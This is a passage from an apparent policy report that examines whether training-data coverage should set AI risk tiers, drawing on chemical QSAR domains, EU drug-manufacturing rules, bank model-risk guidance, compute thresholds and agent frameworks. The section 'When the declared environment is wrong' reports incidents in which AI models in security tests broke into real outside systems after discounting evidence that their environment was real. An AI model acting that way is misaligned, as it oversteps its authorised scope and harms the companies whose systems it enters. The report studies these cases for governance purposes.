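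Accurate predictions for similar substances can also strengthen the case for relying on a prediction outside the model's formal domain. For example, the developer may have set the domain's boundary before anyone had tested that kind of chemical. The OECD gives weight to direct evidence of accuracy as well as distance from the training data.

The framework makes assessments more uniform, but it leaves room for assessors to disagree. The OECD prescribes no method for defining a domain. It also sets no thresholds, because scientists have not agreed on any and the right ones depend on the property and the purpose. Authorities can change the weight they give each check. In the example, a modeller using ranges would put B inside the domain and one using leverage would put it outside, and both could satisfy the OECD's principle. Some statisticians use a leverage multiplier of two instead of three,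 which would lower the cut-off to 0.12 and exclude a substance with a leverage of 0.15.

The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) said after a webinar that the OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* recorded the agency's experience from ten years of evaluating predictions under REACH, and that its practices were not really changing. This suggests some continuity within one agency, but it does not show that different assessors reach the same verdict. To find out, researchers would need to give several assessors the same predictions and count their disagreements. The framework's second edition adds a standard format for reporting results based on several predictions. That should make the reasoning easier to compare, though it does not settle where a domain's boundary should be.

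Developers also have some freedom to set the boundary to their advantage, as carmakers do with an ODD. A narrower domain generally improves a model's accuracy figures, but a wider one makes the model useful for more substances, so a company hoping to avoid a test would prefer the wider one. The separate reliability check limits this problem because the assessor examines the data around the substance regardless of where the developer set the boundary.

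Even a prediction well inside the model's domain may not be accurate enough for the decision. In one of the OECD's examples, a model predicts a solubility of 0.09 milligrams per litre with high uncertainty, and the regulatory threshold is 0.10. The regulator cannot tell from this prediction which side of the threshold the substance is on. If the prediction were 50, the same uncertainty would not affect the decision.

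### The input sample space of a drug factory

Drug factories in the EU follow guidance on good manufacturing practice (GMP), and a proposed annex would extend it to AI. The European Medicines Agency's inspectors wrote the draft with PIC/S, an international group of inspection authorities. The European Commission opened a consultation on it on 7 July 2025, according to RAPS's *European Commission proposes on updated GMP guidelines for AI*. The consultation closed that October, and IntuitionLabs (2026) reports that no final version had replaced the draft by August 2026.

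PIC/S's draft *Annex 22* covers AI in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Whether an application is critical therefore depends on its possible consequences. The draft addresses data coverage by requiring a full description of the data a model should receive, including common and rare variations, which it calls the "input sample space". Someone who knows the manufacturing process must take responsibility for the description, and the factory must approve it before acceptance testing.

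Suppose a factory uses a camera and a classifier to reject cracked glass vials. The classifier's input sample space would include the vial sizes, filling lines, lighting and kinds of crack. The factory would divide this space into subgroups where relevant and test the classifier on enough examples of each for statistical confidence. The classifier would have to do at least as well as the inspection process it replaced.

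Meeting these requirements can take a lot of defective vials. If the factory wants 95% confidence that the classifier misses fewer than 1% of cracked vials, it has to test about 300 cracked vials without a single miss. Doing this for each combination of two filling lines and three vial sizes would take about 1,800 cracked vials, and the factory might have to do the same for other defects. If the classifier only had to match inspectors who missed one cracked vial in ten, 29 vials per subgroup would be enough. A well-run factory may produce very few vials with some defects, and PIC/S discourages the use of artificially generated test data.

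The draft's detailed requirements for representative data, like those in the FDA's controls for medical image analysers, apply to test data. Developers, however, normally derive an applicability domain from the training data.

If the factory starts buying vials from a new glass supplier, the software and its purpose stay the same, so the EU AI Act or the FDA's device rules might not prompt a new assessment. Under the draft annex, the factory would have to evaluate any change to the physical objects that the model uses as input, and fully justify a decision not to retest. This comes close to a re-review trigger based on coverage. But the factory makes the initial judgement itself, and it can evaluate only the changes it knows about. An existing supplier might alter the glass without telling anyone.

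Under the draft, the factory should therefore also check regularly that inputs are still within the sample space, using measures of drift. The draft doesn't specify which measures to use or require the factory to stop the model when an input falls outside. When the model's confidence is very low, the factory should consider having it return "undecided" instead of a guess. Low confidence is an unreliable sign of unfamiliarity, as Li and colleagues found with image models, so some unfamiliar vials would still get a confident answer. But the factory can easily handle the undecided vials, because a person can inspect them or throw them away.

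The draft excludes several kinds of model from critical uses altogether:

- models that continue to learn and adapt while in use
- models that might give different outputs for identical inputs
- generative AI and large language models

The exclusion of models that keep learning is easy to defend, since an acceptance test covers only the model as it was before it changed. The case for requiring identical outputs for the same input is narrower, because repeatability makes tests and investigations easier but doesn't show that the training data covered that input. A fixed classifier can consistently reject a good vial from the new supplier or accept a cracked one.

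In less critical applications, the factory could use generative AI if qualified staff were responsible for checking that its outputs were suitable. GMP-Publishing's *European GMP Regulations* reports that many respondents to the consultation opposed a categorical ban and preferred an approach based on factors such as criticality and intended use. The European Medicines Agency scheduled a workshop for 30 June and 1 July 2026, and GMP-Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that the agency was reassessing the exclusion.

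### Materiality and complexity in banking

Banks use models to approve loans, set prices and estimate how much capital they need. Supervisors mostly expect a bank to keep a list of its models, judge the risk of each and scrutinize the riskier ones more. They rarely approve individual models themselves.

In the United States, the main guidance on model risk in banking was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued in 2011. It linked model risk to complexity, uncertain inputs, the breadth of a model's use and its potential impact. The agencies also asked banks to assess how well the data behind a vendor's model represented their own situation. On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), they also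 withdrew a 1997 bulletin on credit-scoring models.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) bases a model's materiality on its purpose and on exposure, such as the size of the loan portfolio it affects. More material models warrant more rigorous oversight. A model's inherent risk depends on its assumptions, complexity, inputs and data constraints, so a gap in what the data cover can raise the overall risk. But a bank can judge a model immaterial from exposure and purpose alone, and then do little more than monitor it, even if its data are poor.

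The agencies warn that even a sound, accurate model can carry high risk if a bank misapplies it. They advise banks that extend a model beyond its original application to consider analysing the new use and reviewing their controls. The advice concerns a model's purpose more than its data, and it isn't enforceable. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they can act against unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies planned to address in a request for information, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

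The UK gives coverage a larger role. The Bank of England's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), known as SS1/23, has applied since May 2024 to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. Each bank tiers its models by materiality and complexity, and a model's tier affects how often and how rigorously the bank validates and monitors it. If the development data do not represent the bank's own customers, products or assets, the bank should account for this when setting the model's tier, because the predictions are more uncertain.

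Coverage therefore helps decide the tier. Suppose two banks buy the same credit-scoring model, which the vendor built from loans to salaried employees. One bank lends to similar people, and the other lends mostly to the self-employed. Even if their loan portfolios are the same size, the second bank has a reason to put the model in a higher tier. A rule like this could also have distinguished the clinic from the foreign hospital in the skin-classifier example.

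The effect may be modest. The Bank of England doesn't specify how large a coverage gap should raise a model's tier or by how much, and each bank designs its own scale. A model that calculates capital for a huge mortgage book may already be in the top tier, in which case a gap couldn't raise it further. A gap would matter more for a small portfolio whose model might otherwise get little attention.

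Under SS1/23, banks should also record each model's "operating boundaries". For a statistical model, these are the ranges of the data used to estimate it, including how the variables moved together. That definition could catch unusual combinations of values, as leverage does in chemistry. For example, a bank might have data on high earners and on very large loans, but almost none on people with low incomes and very large loans. Banks should assume that using a model beyond these boundaries increases its risk, but they may still use it there. The supervisor's amendments in the Bank of England's *Appendices to LIAF01/26* (2026) left these provisions unchanged.

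*Guideline E-23* (2025), from Canada's financial supervisor, OSFI, takes effect on 1 May 2027 and covers insurers as well as banks. Institutions rate each model's risk using factors such as portfolio size, business purpose, complexity, autonomy and the reliability of the inputs. A material change in a model's use or data can prompt a new rating. The rating and the findings of the model review help determine limits on use. Separately from the rating, the data used to develop a model should represent the population it is meant for.

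| | United States, 2026 | United Kingdom, 2024 | Canada, 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main basis for oversight | Exposure and purpose, alongside inherent risk | Materiality and complexity | Vulnerabilities of the model and the impact of its use |
| Role of coverage | Data constraints contribute to inherent risk | Unrepresentative data count towards the tier | Representative data are a duty, and changed data can prompt a new rating |
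| Use beyond the original purpose | Consider further analysis and controls | Monitor for it and check the results | A material change in use can prompt a new rating |
| Generative AI | Excluded | No specific exclusion | No specific exclusion |

All three approaches leave most of the judgement to the institution. This lets a bank adapt its tiers to its business but makes coverage hard to compare across banks. A bank also has an incentive to judge its data representative, because a higher tier means more validation work.

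### Why limits on single predictions suit chemistry

Chemists can write a molecule's structure in a standard notation, and different people using the same software can calculate the same descriptors from it. A regulator can therefore repeat a developer's comparison of a molecule with the training data, if the developer has disclosed enough about that data. The developers of some commercial models disclose too little for this, and there is no settled boundary for when a molecule counts as beyond the data.

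No such notation exists for most photographs or job applications. A factory can measure the brightness of a vial's image, but brightness doesn't show whether the image contains a new kind of crack. Employers can list an applicant's qualifications, but they have no standard way to measure the distance between a Dutch diploma and a Portuguese one. Developers can instead measure distance using a network's internal features, though the result may differ with another developer's network.

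Agreed descriptors are only part of the explanation, because banks have them too. Income, debt and property value are easy to record, so a bank could calculate the statistical leverage of every loan application, a measure of how far it lies from the rest of the model's data. But the relation between those numbers and default changes with the economy, while a molecule's basic chemistry stays the same from year to year. An applicant whose details closely match the model's data may become much riskier after interest rates rise, and a check on those details alone would miss this concept shift.

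Adding the interest rate to the descriptors creates a different problem. The UK's official rate never rose above 0.75% between 2012 and 2021, but it reached 5.25% in August 2023. A mortgage model built only on data from those earlier years would then have been outside its operating boundaries for the whole portfolio at once. The bank could not have set aside every prediction and waited for better evidence, because it still had to estimate losses and hold enough capital. Banks can adjust a model's results to be more cautious in these conditions, but nobody can check the adjusted figures until borrowers have repaid or defaulted.

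If a substance falls outside a model's domain, chemical regulators can usually ask the company for a laboratory test, which is better than relying on the prediction but may be expensive, slow or require animals. They also assess predictions in a dossier, so they have time to examine each one. An inspection camera may process hundreds of vials a minute, so the check that each image falls within the model's domain has to be automatic. The FDA's applicability test for simulations has a similar aim to the chemical rule, but it covers the evidence for a stated use as a whole instead of each new input.

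A bank could still apply a limit to each loan prediction by sending applications unlike those in its model's data to a human underwriter. This might prevent some bad automated decisions, but the people delayed would mostly be those who resemble few earlier borrowers, such as recent immigrants. If the bank refused these applicants instead of reviewing them, it would never collect the repayment data its model lacks.

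## Can coverage be defined for general-purpose models and agents?

Researchers can define training coverage for a general-purpose model one task at a time if they can search its training data, but nobody has a workable definition for the model as a whole. A bank's credit model has a short list of inputs and one purpose, but people may use the same chatbot to draft a contract, plan a diet and debug a program. Lawmakers and developers therefore sort these models mainly by how much computation went into training them and how they do on tests of dangerous abilities instead.

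### Why the comparison is hard to make

A coverage measure compares the training data with the conditions of use, but outsiders have neither for most leading models. The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the training content. Paul and Nandy (2026) explain in *Governance-as-Code* that a company building on such a model mostly relies on this summary and documents only the data it controls. The European Commission's template for the summary covers the main data sources and, for web material, the top 10% of domain names by amount of content scraped. A hospital could learn from the summary that a model was trained on medical websites, but not how often those sites described ringworm on dark skin.

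Even with full access to the training data, coverage would be hard to define. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) notes that it is hard to say what counts as out-of-distribution for a model trained on so much text. To get around this, the paper trained a small model from scratch on simple machine-written stories that should contain no spelling mistakes, then tested it on stories with mistakes added. Nobody could be as confident that a particular kind of input was missing from trillions of words of internet text.

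Later training complicates the comparison further. Developers first train a language model to predict text and then train it again on selected tasks, often by rewarding good answers. A subject could therefore be plentiful in the first stage but missing from the second, which teaches the model how to act. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) argue that the second stage inevitably differs from deployment. They built models that learned their training tasks and then failed in planned ways outside them. Because the models were deliberately artificial, the work shows that such failures are possible but not how common they are.

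Companies also change what surrounds the model. Paul and Nandy give the example of a credit-advice chatbot that looks up documents before answering. When its owner rebuilds the document collection, the rate of made-up answers rises from 4% to 9%. The model is unchanged, so they think the update would not count as a "substantial modification" under the Act and nobody would have to reassess the chatbot. New prompts and small add-on modules raise the same problem.

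Test coverage is easier to study because many tests are public. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) used a language model to match tasks from 43 benchmarks for AI agents (systems that use tools to carry out tasks) to a US government catalogue of occupations. Together the benchmarks covered 56.5% of the domains of work and 85.4% of the skills, but a single task was enough for a category to count as covered. Management accounted for only 1.4% of the matched examples and legal work for 0.3%, although most of the work in both fields is digital. Size was again a poor guide to coverage. One benchmark with 12,251 online shopping tasks covered 8.7% of the domains, while another with 220 varied tasks covered 47.8%.

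### Do language models fail more on rare tasks?

Language models usually do better on common versions of a task than on rare ones, although more capable models have narrowed the gap on simple tasks. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) compared common and rare versions of seven tasks, including different rules for turning English into Pig Latin. The models of the time did substantially better on the common version of each.

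A year later, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) tested o1, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. On a task about acronyms, o1 scored 100% on the common version and 99.9% on the rare one. But on ciphers that shift each letter along the alphabet, it did better with the common type of shift unless the answer was highly probable text. It also sometimes needed more reasoning for the rare version of a task, even when its accuracy on both versions was nearly the same.

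These comparisons cannot separate rarity from difficulty, since people may write less about harder things, but experiments that control the training data can. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, trained small models on ordinary text mixed with sentences stating which of two countries is larger. When these sentences made up 0.01% of the data or less, the models never learned to compare areas and ended up choosing whichever country appeared in a particular position in the question. At 0.1% they learned the comparison partway through training, and at 1% they learned it early.

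Even late in training, the models were more accurate when the right answer was the country that the text mentioned more often. Every country appeared in the data, so checking for missing countries would have found no gap. The sentences had the same wording as the test questions, so the exact thresholds are a poor guide to ordinary use. However, much larger models trained on natural text went through similar phases in the same order, though some phases were absent for some tasks and model sizes.

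The number of examples needed also depends on the model. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) inserted new tasks into the training text of models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They varied the frequency from about 1,000 examples in every batch of training data to one example in every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the rare tasks. The researchers' explanation is that a small model makes a little progress whenever a rare example appears, but updates from common tasks overwrite it before the next one arrives, while a larger model retains more of that progress. Two models trained on identical data can therefore have very different abilities, even though their coverage is the same by any count. The largest models tested were much smaller than today's leading ones.

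Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, offer a measure that works when the training data are known:

cross-entropy = −Σ *Q*(*w*) log₂ *P*(*w*)

Here *Q*(*w*) is a word's share of the words in a test, *P*(*w*) is its share of the training data, and the sum runs over every word in the test. A lower value means a better match. If the value falls by one bit, the geometric average of the test words' shares of the training data doubles.

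The researchers ranked the documents in one collection by how well they matched seven tests. They trained models on equal amounts of text from the best-matching 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of documents. Accuracy on the seven tests rose almost exactly linearly as the mismatch between documents and tests fell, by about 14 percentage points per bit (a correlation of −0.997 across the five versions). Accuracy on four other tests showed no such trend.

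This is a much closer link between coverage and accuracy than the hospital studies found, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers had the whole training set and knew the test in advance. The models were small and only had to pick the most probable of several given answers. The measure ignores word order, so it treats "the drug caused the rash" and "the rash caused the drug" as the same. A regulator could not calculate the measure for a commercial chatbot without the developer's data and a sample of what people will ask.

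### Unfamiliar programming languages

When the training data are secret, researchers have to estimate rarity from public sources. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five advanced models on the same 80 programming problems in different languages. The best models solved all of them in Python or JavaScript, but no model solved more than 11.2% in any of five obscure languages. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, had about 340 times as many projects labelled Python as Brainfuck, the most common of the five, and over 60,000 times as many as Shakespeare, the rarest. Adding three solved examples to the instructions raised the average score by only 0.8 points.

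Lack of training data only partly explains the errors, because the inventors of these languages also made them awkward on purpose. Brainfuck, for example, has only eight commands. An equally rare language with a conventional design might cause far fewer errors.

The kind of failure also varied with how rare the language was. In the three rarest languages, 70–100% of GPT-5.4's attempts failed before the program could start. In the two more common ones, the programs more often ran but gave wrong answers. Partial coverage may therefore be more dangerous than none, because a wrong answer is harder for an overseer to notice than a program that won't start.

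The picture changed when models could use tools. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, let six agents edit files, run their programs and submit up to three answers per problem. GPT-5.4 averaged 99.7% on four of the obscure languages, while Kimi K2.5 averaged 11.3%. The two papers used different procedures, so the improvement is not a clean measure of what tools contribute. (Developers have since released stronger models than either of these.)

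The strongest agents often avoided writing in the unfamiliar language by writing a Python program to generate the Brainfuck code. They then tested the result and corrected the Python. When the researchers banned this method, GPT-5.4 solved 29 of the 80 Brainfuck problems, down from 79, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 27, down from 64. A count of Brainfuck programs in the training data could not have predicted that the agents would turn a rare task into a common one, writing Python.

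Rarity did not correctly rank the languages by difficulty. Brainfuck is the most common of the four on GitHub, but five of the six agents had their worst or joint-worst score on it. Scores on a standard benchmark of software repairs were also little help in predicting that some agents would almost completely fail in an unfamiliar language, since all six scored between 73% and 80%.

For an agent, the useful thing to assess is the whole system, including the model's tools and instructions. With the same training data each time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems by itself, 12 with written advice on the method, and 64 with ready-made helper code.

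### Compute thresholds and Annex XIII

The EU AI Act uses breadth to decide which models count as general-purpose. Such a model must display "significant generality" and be able to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. General-purpose models with "systemic risk" face stricter rules. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The provider can try to rebut this presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

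A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) processed. A model with 100 billion parameters would reach the EU threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. Training twice on the same text would double the compute without adding any new subjects, so compute is only a rough proxy for the breadth of the data. It also doesn't indicate where people use the model.

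The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk using the criteria in Annex XIII:

| Annex XIII criterion | What it captures |
|---|---|
| Parameters and training compute | Scale, whatever the data contain |
| Quality or size of the training data | Mainly the amount of data |
| Types of input and output, such as text or images | Breadth, in broad categories |
| Capability tests, including the number of tasks, adaptability, autonomy and access to tools | Breadth of ability, and part of what the model can act on |
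| Reach in the EU market, presumed at 10,000 registered business users | Exposure |
| Number of registered end users | Exposure |

The capability criterion is the best proxy for breadth of use, because a model that can do many tasks without further training will probably attract many kinds of user. Access to tools is the only item that concerns the environment. But it can include both a tool that searches a company's own files and one that searches the public web, although the second exposes the model to far more situations that nobody has listed.

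Under Annex XIII's data criterion, a larger dataset makes a model more likely to enter the stricter tier. A coverage trigger would often have the opposite effect, because a larger dataset will often leave fewer gaps. The Annex XIII criterion fits the tier's purpose of catching models capable enough to do harm on a large scale, whereas a coverage trigger would catch systems likely to make mistakes. A regulator might reasonably want both, but neither can replace the other.

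American state laws rely on compute in a similar way. California's SB 53 covers models trained on a "broad data set" with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. Training on broad data therefore helps bring a model under the law, and nobody has to check whether the data suit a particular use. Maldonado explains in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that California's strictest rules apply only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue. New York's RAISE Act originally had a $100 million floor on computing costs and covered models distilled from larger ones (trained to imitate them). Amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's wording.

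Maldonado objects that compute is becoming a worse measure of capability. Training methods keep getting more efficient, small models can inherit abilities from large ones, and reasoning models use much of their computation while answering questions. Maldonado proposes that officials regularly update a definition based on capability. This would track dangerous abilities more closely, but would still give a model the same tier whether it runs in a closed laboratory or on the open internet.

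### Capability thresholds in developers' frameworks

Many leading developers also have their own risk tiers. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in 2025, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and the "Critical" threshold if it could open unprecedented ones. Each threshold calls for stronger safeguards.

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from an Oxford workshop, explains that such tiers are based mostly on capability evaluations, which are simpler than estimating the likelihood and severity of harm. But these evaluations establish only a lower limit on what a model can do, and they can miss dangers when its abilities are uneven. The programming results illustrate both limitations. Without tools, GPT-5.4 solved none of the problems in a language called Whitespace, but as an agent it solved all of them.

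Most capability tests also measure little about where a model is deployed. A model's score on a hacking test is the same whether its owner keeps it on an isolated computer or gives it access to a power company's network. Caputo and colleagues want tiers to include a model of the deployment environment and, where possible, numerical estimates of harm. In their illustration, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable. A coverage gap could raise such an estimate by making failure more likely. But by environment they mostly mean threats, such as how skilled malicious users are. A model used in a hospital with no malicious users may still encounter situations its developers never considered.

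### Do any agent schemes grade openness?

None of the main schemes for agents grades openness itself. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role, which goes from operator, who directs the work, to collaborator, consultant, approver and finally observer. It treats autonomy as a design choice separate from capability and the environment. An agent that renames files in one folder can therefore be at the same level as one that answers letters from the public, if their users only watch.

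This separation makes sense for describing an agent, because it stops one label from covering several properties. It also means a regulator who used only these levels would ignore the environment.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, come closer. They grade agents on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Generality is the breadth of tasks an agent can handle. Efficacy combines how much an agent can change its environment with whether that environment is simulated, mediated (the agent acts through people or other systems) or physical. These types mainly show how directly an agent's actions affect the world. A robot in a fenced warehouse works in a physical environment, but people can largely list the conditions there. An agent that browses the web works in a mediated environment, where any stranger can put something new in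 front of it.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework for agentic AI in January 2026. It advises organisations to judge an agent's risk by factors such as its use case, its access to sensitive data and outside systems, the reversibility of its actions, its autonomy and the complexity of its task. They should then restrict the agent's tools and permissions accordingly. Access to outside systems is the best proxy for openness in any of these schemes, since an agent confined to an internal database encounters far fewer unexpected inputs than one that reads the web. But the framework has no scale for openness and no fixed tiers, so two companies could weigh the same access differently while both following the advice.

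An overseer can check permissions before launch, but limited permissions do not guarantee a closed environment. An agent allowed only to read incoming email can still receive input from anyone.

### When the declared environment is wrong

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, examines four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests.

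The problem in Anthropic's incidents was that the actual environment differed from the one the testers had declared. Unfamiliarity with the task does not seem to have caused the failures, since the models were competent enough to break in. The connection did not change the models' training compute, their capabilities or the amount of human supervision, so a tier based on any of these would have been the same without it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scheme would have classed the declared environment as simulated, making the agents appear less able to affect the world than they were.

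A rare combination of features in the training data might still have contributed to these incidents, though whether it did is unknown. A dataset could contain many simulated security exercises and many descriptions of real networks, but few cases in which the instructions describe a simulation while the evidence points to a real company. An analyst who counted simulations and real networks separately would miss that gap, as with the huskies in snow.

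A tier based on the environment would not have helped if it had relied on the testers' description, because they believed the system was isolated. Someone would have had to confirm the isolation independently, for instance by checking before each test that the machines could not reach any outside address.

### An operational design domain for each application

Heidy Khlaaf's *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) extends the operational design domain (ODD), a description of a system's surroundings, from driving to AI systems in general, including general-purpose models. The paper, first published by the security company Trail of Bits and posted to arXiv in 2026, argues that assessing a general-purpose model without an ODD is intractable because the model has too many possible uses. Similarly, aviation authorities approve a particular aircraft design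 against particular requirements, and have no approval for a generic vehicle.

Khlaaf's ODD has five categories:

- application or domain, such as health, law or finance
- users and agents, including the people whose data the system uses and anyone who supervises it
- vector, meaning the part of the system through which harm could arise, such as its sensors, training data or interface
- protected characteristics, such as age, race and disability
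- assets, such as data, equipment and money

An assessor picks an application, works through combinations of the other categories and records the hazards that could result. The assessor then rates each hazard by severity and likelihood. The developer reduces the worst risks, and the assessor rates them again. A general-purpose model needs a separate assessment for each intended use.

The application domain is therefore one part of the ODD, not an alternative to it. Khlaaf treats gaps in coverage as a possible hazard. One example is a skin-cancer classifier that is used on non-white skin although its training data do not properly represent some groups. The sample form rates the severity as "critical", the second highest of four categories, and the likelihood as "probable", the second highest of five.

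Khlaaf does not explain how to use the training data to choose a likelihood rating such as "probable". The paper leaves estimating likelihood to future work and includes no measure of coverage, so two assessors could agree that dark skin was under-represented in a classifier's training data and still choose different ratings. The categories also include no grade for openness. An assessor could record that a chatbot has a public interface, but would have no rule for treating it as more open than one used by ten trained employees.

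An ODD is harder to enforce for a chatbot than for a car. A driverless taxi can check its position against a map, but a chatbot's user can move from recipes to drug doses in one sentence. To keep a general-purpose model inside its ODD, the company would need software that recognised requests outside it, and that software could miss unfamiliar requests, as out-of-distribution detectors do. A narrow product can avoid part of this problem by replacing the open text box with a form.

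Agents are easier to confine in one respect, because engineers can block access to systems outside the ODD even if the model fails to detect the boundary. For a security test, the ODD could require an isolated network and specify who must verify the isolation. This limit on use would apply to every model in the test, regardless of how much computation was used to train it.

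## Should coverage decide the tier?

Training coverage should be a second criterion that adds to the oversight a system's use already requires. It should not decide the tier alone, because it doesn't measure how much harm an error would do. Several arguments that seem to be about tiers instead support milder measures, such as a duty within a tier or a re-review trigger.

### Different chances of failure in one domain

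The basic argument for coverage is that two systems in the same domain can differ greatly in how likely they are to fail. Suppose the skin classifier misses 5 of every 100 melanomas at its home clinic and 20 of every 100 at the foreign hospital. If each missed melanoma does the same harm, the expected harm is four times as high at the hospital, but a tier based on domain is the same in both places. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) argue more generally in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that an assessor can use a label such as "healthcare" to find the right questions, but not to answer them for a particular system.

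The best reply comes from Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*. They ask what the Act means when it defines risk as a "combination" of probability and severity. One reading is expected risk:

expected risk = Σ *P*(*E*) × *s*(*E*)

Here *P*(*E*) is the probability of a harmful event, *s*(*E*) is its severity, and the sum runs over all such events. Another reading is "severity-first", in which the regulator sets a threshold for severity and estimates probability only for systems above it. Gasiola and colleagues think the Act is closer to this reading. Checking severity first saves effort, since probabilities are hard to estimate and the worst harms may happen too rarely to count. On this reading, coverage belongs among the requirements for high-risk systems, where the Act already puts it.

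This is a good answer for the skin classifier, which is above the severity threshold anyway, but a poor one for systems below the threshold, because nobody has to estimate how often they fail. Suppose a home-insurance model misprices 1 in 1,000 quotes for city homes and 1 in 50 for rural homes, which its training data lack. In 100,000 quotes of each kind, it would misprice 100 for city homes and 2,000 for rural ones. Gasiola and colleagues warn that harm can look improbable in any one interaction and still add up across many people. The argument therefore supports examining some systems that a list of domains leaves out, and mainly supports stricter duties for systems already on the list.

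### A known cause of failure

Poor coverage is also a known cause of failure, because models usually do worse where they lack training examples, as they did in the tests at outside hospitals. A regulator who knows that a model was trained on no patients over 80 can ask for tests on them. Knowing only that the model is used for diagnosis would not point to a particular test.

A system used beyond its training data will not necessarily fail. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI systems could cause catastrophes, finds no general rule that the risk of catastrophe rises with distance from the training data. The risk depends on which features have changed and whether safe behaviour relies on them. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, notes that a model made robust to one kind of shift is not reliably robust to others.

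Missing examples are only one of several causes of failure. Mukundan and colleagues point out that an applicant can resemble the training data on every recorded feature and still differ in something nobody recorded. The American health-cost algorithm was biased even though its data covered Black patients well. A rule can therefore reasonably raise a system's tier because of poor coverage, but it should not lower the tier because of good coverage.

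### Better data or better paperwork?

Even if coverage can only raise the tier, makers can avoid the stricter tier by closing gaps in their training data. Under the EU's list, the Dutch hiring company gets the same tier whatever data it trains on. A coverage trigger would give it a reason to collect Portuguese applications before selling in Portugal, or to sell only in the Netherlands.

It might be cheaper for a maker to shrink the measured gap between training data and use than to shrink the real one. If the maker leaves scanner make out of its list of features, the calculation omits every missing combination that involves scanner make. A vague operational design domain (ODD) has a similar effect. The maker could also compare its training data with a sample of patients chosen to resemble it.

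Gasiola and colleagues use the term "risk hacking" for choosing the method of estimating risk that gives the most favourable answer. For instance, a provider that estimates the probability of harm only from harms it has observed has a reason to collect little data, because if it observes no harms, its estimate is zero. A provider could also hide gaps in coverage by using a small sample. If 1 patient in 200 has scars from tuberculosis, a random sample of 200 patients has a 37% chance of including none of them, and the gap would then go unnoticed.

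Makers can game domain tiers too, since they declare the intended purpose themselves, but a false purpose is easier to catch than a misleading list of features. A company that sells software to recruiters will struggle to hide that it is used for hiring, while only an expert could say whether the list should include the make of the scanner.

A regulator could remove most of this freedom by choosing the features and the reference sample itself for each type of product. It could also encourage makers to collect more data by using the upper limit, at 95% confidence, on the share of patients with a feature. If none of 200 patients has the scars, the true share could still be about 1.5%, compared with 0.15% if none of 2,000 has them. Gaming is therefore a strong objection to letting makers define their own coverage, but a weaker one where a regulator understands the product well enough to define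 it for them, which is realistic for mammography software and much less so for a chatbot.

### Lists that go out of date

A list of domains is fixed until someone amends it, while a coverage measure can change as soon as the patients do. Coverage is therefore useful when a product's surroundings change and the evidence for it may no longer apply. It doesn't help when the list itself goes out of date because people invent a harmful use that lawmakers had not considered. The EU banned AI that makes intimate images of people without consent because of what those systems produce, and no measure of gaps in their training data would have identified the problem.

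Liability could also respond to such changes, because it applies while a system is in use. Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, proposed making it the main mechanism for regulating AI. They were commenting on the draft AI Act, whose duties on data quality and human oversight they considered problematic. Under their proposal, a firm whose system broke the law would have to know what data it had trained the system on and how to retrain it. They separate endogenous sources of harm, which arise inside the system, from exogenous ones, which come from outside, and they divide liability between developers and deployers. For the software that detects pneumonia on X-rays, these two distinctions could produce a matrix like this:

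| | Endogenous source | Exogenous source |
|---|---|---|
| Developer liable | The company trained the software on wrongly labelled X-rays | The software fails on a new machine that the company had said it supported |
| Deployer liable | The hospital retrained the software on its own images and made it worse | The hospital used the software on children, against the instructions |

Both cases on the right involve a coverage gap, but a different party can best prevent the harm in each. The company can test the new machine before promising that the software supports it, and only the hospital knows that it has started scanning children.

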